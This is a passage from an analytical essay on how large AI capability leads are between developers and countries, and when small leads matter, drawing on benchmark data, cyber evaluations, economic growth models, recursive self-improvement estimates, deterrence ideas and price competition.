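Something similar has happened with Chinese models. Epoch AI finds that they trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. The lag was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, but the frontier had barely moved for most of that time. The November version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released that same May, scores only about 3 points more than GPT-4. When Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026, it was about level with the six-month-old Gemini 3 Pro but 8 points behind the leader, so the lag had more than halved since May 2024 even though the gap in ability had more than doubled.

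For the same reason, the shorter lag AISI reports for open models on cyber tasks does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. The middle of its range fell from 8 months to 5.5, but the gap has grown if the best models' cyber skills are now improving more than 45 percent faster than they were in 2025.

### How late is DeepSeek V4 Pro?

Lags also depend on what counts as catching up. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, show by how much:

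- DeepSeek's own technical paper, as quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, puts it 3 to 6 months behind the frontier.
- AISI's range for recent open models on cyber tasks, which includes V4 Pro, is 4 to 7 months.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, puts it about 8 months behind on a suite of tests in five domains.
- On Epoch's index it has 149.7 points. That is just short of GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. If a difference of one point counts as level, V4 Pro also matches GPT-5 Pro, which had held the lead until five months before.

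A difference of three quarters of a point on the index can therefore change this model's lag from five months to more than eight. That difference in lag is larger than any change in the lags of open models in the earlier table, so a shift from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend.

Epoch AI's figure for open models in general has the same weakness. Epoch reports a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, but the frontier rose about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, so a four-month lag should correspond to a gap of about 5 points. The four-month figure comes from a lenient rule. Epoch recalculates the index many times with randomly resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of those versions. Under a stricter rule, in which the open model's actual score must be higher,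 the lag is six months, which corresponds to 8 points at the same rate.

The true lags may be longer than all of these estimates. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. CFR argues that the gap may be widening because American companies now use AI to develop their next models faster. None of the estimates covers models released after July 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

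### Four explanations

Close results could come from ceilings, from the spread of methods and outputs, from diminishing returns to compute, or from similar spending. Each makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong:

| Explanation | On harder tests | In other data |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings on the tests | Gaps widen | Gaps shrink again as the new tests fill up |
| Methods spread | Gaps stay narrow | Followers match old leaders with much less compute |
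| Followers copy outputs | Gaps widen where there was nothing to copy | Followers do worse on private tests than on public ones |
| Diminishing returns | Gaps stay narrow in ability | Even large differences in compute produce small leads |
| Similar spending | Gaps stay narrow between equal spenders | Gaps are wide between unequal spenders |

Methods and outputs have separate rows because they lead to opposite predictions for hard tests. A company that learns a better training method can use it on anything, while a model trained on a rival's answers may be good only at questions like the ones the rival answered.

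Harder tests have separated models that had looked equal. ARC-AGI-3 did this with Astra and Opus 5, though much of the gap depended on the software around the models. By late November 2026 the leading companies' scores on that test were also close, but they were near the maximum, so this is no evidence that the companies' models converged in ability.

The best evidence on Chinese models is a joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the test, ExploitBench, which uses 41 security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 scored far lower and failed at the hardest levels, although it beat GLM-5.2, one of the two open models in AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag. A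 model can evidently be only a few months behind and still score much lower on a hard test.

Ceiling effects can't fully explain the narrow gap. The index combines more than 50 benchmarks on an open-ended scale, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still only 0.3 points apart.

Trailing developers seem to match older leading models with much less compute. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 10²⁵, a fiftieth as much, and released it nine months later with a slightly higher score. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative, but even if it were five times too high, V4 Pro would have used a tenth of the compute. Diminishing returns could explain why Grok 4's extra compute gave it only a small lead, but not why it had no lead at all, so better methods, better data or copying must have made up the difference.

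Stanford HAI gives a similar example: OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than Grok 4. It gets comparable results on several benchmarks, which the institute attributes to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. A ceiling effect could contribute to the similar scores here too.

But if only methods had spread, Kimi K3 should have done better on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests its result may be due to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Open models' weaker results on private tests would fit this, but Epoch has another plausible explanation, that their developers tune them harder for the public tests. To tell copying from a ceiling effect, an evaluator would need public and private tasks of equal difficulty. The gap would be wider on the private tasks if copying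 were the cause, but the same on both if there were a ceiling effect.

**Diminishing returns.** Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* gives the United States about ten times the compute but a lead of only about seven months. That looks like a poor return, and a rough calculation supports this. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold, or four doublings, and the best score on the index rose from 126 to 155, or about 7 points per doubling. The seven-to-one compute ratio between the United States and China is 2.8 doublings, but the gap in scores is 8 points, or just under 3 points per doubling.

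The two figures differ because methods also improved over those two years. If American and Chinese developers had the same methods at any given time, the second figure would be the return to compute alone, and better methods would account for more than half of the first. Chinese developers probably lack some of the newest methods, in which case the return to compute is lower still. But if they rent a lot of compute abroad, the real compute ratio is smaller than seven and the return is higher. Country totals are also only a rough measure of the compute each developer can use.

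A low return to compute is not necessarily a falling one. Showing that compute has become less decisive would require comparing the ability gap per doubling of compute at two dates, but no published series gives the compute of American and Chinese developers year by year on the same basis as their scores. The limited evidence available suggests the opposite. The gap on the index grew from 5 points to 8 in ten months, so unless China's relative compute fell sharply over that period, a doubling of compute corresponded to a larger lead at the end than at the start. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's real problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that it had never been money.

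Close results among the leading American companies are unsurprising because their spending is similar. OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute. Even if the odds of winning were proportional to compute, which is Jones's rule of thumb for Hex, OpenAI would win only 59 percent of the time. Companies with much less compute are mostly further back. SpaceXAI had about a third of OpenAI's compute and is 12 points behind on the index. Chinese developers are 8 points behind, and the six largest Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

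Compute and model scores are only loosely related. Google DeepMind had nearly as much compute as OpenAI but was 6 points behind in June 2026, while Anthropic had less than Google and was almost level with the leader. SpaceXAI trails the best Chinese model by 4 points, although its compute was equal to about 30 percent of the estimate for all of China. Five companies are too few to separate the effect of compute from the effects of skill, strategy and release dates.

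Spending plans for 2026 will provide a better test. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic is also securing more compute, some of which it rents from SpaceX. If OpenAI ends up with several times Anthropic's compute and their models still score about the same on tests that leave room for higher scores, similar spending will no longer explain the tie.

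## When can a small lead still decide the outcome?

A lead that hardly shows in one game can settle a long match. Suppose an engine wins 12 percent of its games against a rival, draws 80 percent and loses 8 percent. Its expected score is 0.52, an Elo lead of only 14 points. If the games are independent, longer matches turn out like this:

| Games in the match | Engine wins the match | Match ends level | Engine loses the match |
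|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| 10 | 46% | 28% | 25% |
| 100 | 78% | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, but the typical swing from luck grows only with the square root of that number. The engine's expected lead is 4 points after 100 games, with a typical swing of 4.5, and 40 points after 1,000 games, with a swing of 14. Stockfish's run of titles fits this pattern.

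A small edge near perfect play can still decide a match, but the match has to be much longer when more games end in draws. If 98 percent of games were draws and the engine still won three games for every two it lost, about 20 of 1,000 games would have a winner, as many as in 100 games in the table. The engine would again win about 78 percent of the time, but in a 1,000-game match.

### Which AI contests add up?

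Sales resemble a long match because millions of customers choose separately. Suppose 12 percent of them prefer one model, 8 percent prefer the other, and the rest choose at random. Having so many customers makes the better model almost certain to finish ahead, but it doesn't widen the lead, and the model still gets only 52 percent of the market. A one-point lead is enough to win a chess title, but in a market, customers who chose the other product can keep it. A small lead in sales therefore decides the contest only if coming first brings a separate prize, such as becoming the standard that other software companies build for.

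Customers also influence each other, read the same reviews and copy the same competitors. If any two customers' choices have a correlation of 0.01, the better model's chance of finishing ahead among 1,000 customers drops from about 90 percent to about 65 percent. With a million customers it is still about 66 percent, because adding customers doesn't average out the luck they share.

Some contests happen only once, such as when a government awards one large contract or picks one supplier for its armed forces. In such a contest, a small lead leaves most of the outcome to chance.

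Cyber operations add up in another way, because the attacker and the defender count results differently. Take two AI systems that succeed in 30 and 60 percent of their attempts at some task, and give each five independent attempts:

| What counts as success | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, which must work | 30% | 60% |
| At least one of five works | 83% | 99% |
| At least three of five work | 16% | 68% |
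| All five work | 0.2% | 8% |

A small lead in defence can decide the outcome when attacks are repeated, because the defender has to stop every attempt. A defence that stops 99 percent of independent attempts has a 37 percent chance of stopping all of a hundred, while one that stops 99.9 percent has a 90 percent chance. The two would look almost the same on a test of single attempts. Repetition narrows the gap between two attacking systems, since an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

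### Thirty-two steps in a row

A long task resembles the bottom row of that table, because one failure can make the whole task fail. The British institute AISI has a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it, The Decoder reports. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

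UC Today notes that the same model completed more than 85 percent of AISI's shorter "Apprentice" tasks, roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The first version that AISI tested finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. If every step were equally hard and independent, those rates would require success on 96.3 and 98.4 percent of individual steps, so a difference of about two points per step would double the chance of finishing. Real steps vary in difficulty, so this only illustrates the effect. The gap could also be due to chance, because with ten attempts each, two equally good systems would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

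Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's first simulation, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did so too, in 3 of 10 attempts. In the same round of tests, which included the newer Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview was still the only model to complete AISI's second simulation, also in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

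The value of a short lead depends on what the leader can do with it. When Anthropic announced the model, it started an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Attackers who get a similar model later can't exploit flaws that were fixed during the lead. A lead of a few weeks would matter much less to a company selling ordinary office work.

A small lead also makes it more likely, though not certain, that the leader will cross a threshold first. Suppose the leader is expected to get there four months before its rival. It will be first 92 percent of the time if each side's actual date typically misses its expected date by two months, but only 59 percent of the time if the typical miss is a year. A four-month lead is therefore little advantage when the timing of a breakthrough is very hard to predict.

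### Tasks without a top score

When tasks can get longer without limit, a tiny difference in reliability can become a large difference in what a system can do. Suppose one AI system fails on 0.1 percent of steps and another on 0.2 percent, and a single failure ruins the task. They would complete 99.9 and 99.8 percent of one-step tasks, but 37 and 14 percent of 1,000-step tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives time horizons at both 50 and 80 percent reliability. In this example, the better system's horizon is 693 steps at 50 percent reliability and 223 at 80 percent, compared with 346 and 111 for the other system. The better system can therefore handle jobs twice as long at either level.

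This holds only if failures are permanent. A system that notices and corrects its mistakes can finish long jobs despite frequent slips, so its failure rate on short tasks is a poor guide to its horizon. Even if the scale has no upper limit, buyers may not pay for the highest levels. The engineer from the first section whose jobs have a fixed length has no use for a horizon longer than those jobs.

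### Leads that feed themselves

So far the lead has stayed the same size, but it may grow if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models this possibility for two blocs of countries after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human labour in any task. The model tracks the leader's advantage in technology, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in hardware.

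When neither side is short of hardware, two equations determine what happens after the initial head start has faded:

change in technology lead = b × deployment lead − f × technology lead

change in deployment lead = c × technology lead − g × deployment lead

The numbers f and g measure how fast each lead fades through imitation and catching up. b measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and c measures how much AI's spread benefits from better technology. If f is positive, leads shrink when f × g is larger than b × c and grow when f × g is smaller.

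Suppose f and g are both 0.2, and the leader starts with equal leads in technology and deployment. Both leads halve every seven years if b and c are 0.1, and double every seven years if b and c are 0.3. Because leads in the model are logarithmic, doubling one turns a twofold advantage into a fourfold one. The size of the original lead doesn't change these rates, only how long it takes to reach a given gap.

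A hardware shortage slows the leader's deployment but can also protect its lead. The leader's higher income buys more chips and data centres, which allow wider use. Wider use improves the technology and raises income again. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat.

Nobody has measured most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years. They covered four lengths of head start and two speeds of investment. These are the results for the shortest and longest head starts:

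| Head start | Investment | Leads close | Leads widen slowly | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A hundredfold gap after 20 years means the leader's income grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. A head start eight times as long made a gap that large more common, but hardly changed how often gaps closed. In the simulations where the gap widened slowly, the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years.

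These shares depend heavily on one range and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the fading rate f from −0.5 to 0.3, so five eighths of the range is negative. A negative value means the technology lead grows by itself, as it might if AI systems did the research on their successors, and in the model such a lead can't close. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a negative f. Roughly 1,500 of the 4,000 simulations should have had a technology lead that faded by itself. Of those, only 82 reached the hundredfold gap, and more than half ended with the blocs converging.

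The value of −0.5 rests on the assumptions that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards general technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after imitation. Sytsma presents the simulations as a range of possible outcomes rather than a forecast. The headline figures of 39 to 62 percent reflect the chosen inputs more than the world.

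In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that incomes could diverge even if the best AI models converge, because a follower that copies a model does not also get the leader's data centres or customers. The argument is sound within its limits, but in the simulations a fading technology lead rarely led to extreme dominance. When it did, it took a median of about 14.5 years, compared with 10 years for a self-reinforcing lead.

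A follower has more chance of stopping the slower kind of divergence. In one set of simulations, the follower restricted the leader's technology and hardware once the leader had five times the follower's income. The strongest restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases where the technology lead faded by itself, but in only 12 percent of cases where it didn't. The follower's chances therefore depend heavily on whether advances in AI speed up further AI research.

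### Does AI research feed itself yet?

Probably not strongly enough to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure the strength of the loop through which better AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones. Their calculation uses algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same ability. It has three steps:

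1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more effort eventually yields about 1 percent more efficiency.
2. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. To sustain the loop, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by another 1 percent. That requires about 15 percent more effort for each point on the index.

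To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. The gain would have had to be about twelvefold to reach it.

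Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But they expect the return per point to keep rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still enlarge a lead. At 9 percent a point, each 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 0.56 percent, then 56 percent of that, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. In this model, a company that maintained 20 percent more research effort than its rival would eventually have algorithms 52 percent more efficient, instead of 20 percent. Its lead on the index from this source would be 2.7 points instead of 1.2. In contest terms, the loop raises the exponent on research effort from 1 to 2.3.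 The calculation assumes that the loop's strength stays constant and that neither company learns from the other, so it probably overstates the effect.

Differences in computing power may matter too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that efficiency in the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If both figures held, the yearly multiplier would be two thirds larger for a developer at the largest scale than for a small one, even if both knew the same methods. But the same pattern could limit a runaway leader, because its new algorithms might be of little use until it had enough hardware to run them at scale.

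An acceleration could also end early because some parts of AI development have low ceilings. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" when AI improves such parts quickly and the parts it can't help with then limit further progress.

A METR experiment shows how hard further gains can be. Volunteers had made the training of a small language model 33 times as fast in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models the same task and a budget of up to $10,000, starting from a record set in March 2026. The models made only small improvements. METR estimates, with some uncertainty, that human contributors needed about 16 hours for each further 1 percent improvement.

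### When neither side can use its lead

In the past, followers have tended to catch up. Sytsma points out that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded through imitation and diminishing returns, even though Britain tried to stop its technology from spreading. An AI leader may also struggle to turn income into hardware. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

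Rivals may also prevent a leader from using its advantage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that they called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, they would threaten to sabotage its project. The idea borrows from nuclear deterrence, where a few more missiles add little once each side can survive an attack and strike back.

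A small lead might not matter in such a standoff. Let q be the chance that the rival can stop the bid. If the leader would gain as much from success as it would lose from failure, the bid is worthwhile only when q is below 50 percent, so a lead that reduces q from 80 to 75 percent doesn't change the decision. If the leader would lose only a quarter as much as it would gain, the threshold rises to 80 percent, and the same lead could make the bid worthwhile.

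For the standoff to hold, each side must notice the other's bid for dominance in time and be able to stop it. Such a bid is harder to detect than activity at a missile silo, because a decisive advance could come from better algorithms in an ordinary data centre. If AI advances quickly sped up further research, each side would have less time to respond. The threat of sabotage could also start a conflict, especially if a state mistakes commercial training for a bid for dominance. A standoff is a kind of draw, so it appeals only to states that value a draw enough to give up their chance of winning.

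### When buyers choose on price

If two models both do a job well enough, the buyer has no reason to pay more for the better one. Each company can then take the other's customers by charging slightly less, so if each model costs its maker 10 cents a job to run, the price falls towards 10 cents. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883.

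Now suppose that every buyer values the leader's slightly better work at one extra cent. The leader can charge just under 11 cents and take every customer. Its small lead decides who gets the sales, but it earns less than a cent a job. If the follower then cuts its running cost to 8 cents, it can charge just under 9 and win all the customers back. The leader would have to sell below cost to keep them.

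Real markets are less extreme. Buyers have different needs, and changing suppliers takes work. Companies can also run short of chips. If neither of two competing companies has enough to serve everyone, customers turned away by one must go to the other, so prices can stay well above cost. The company with more computing power then sells more, even if the two models are equally good.

If both sides had plenty of chips, a price war would weaken the income loop in Sytsma's model, because a leader earning a fraction of a cent per job would have little to spend on its next data centre. It would need customers with jobs that only its model can do, or investors willing to pay for the hardware before such customers appear.
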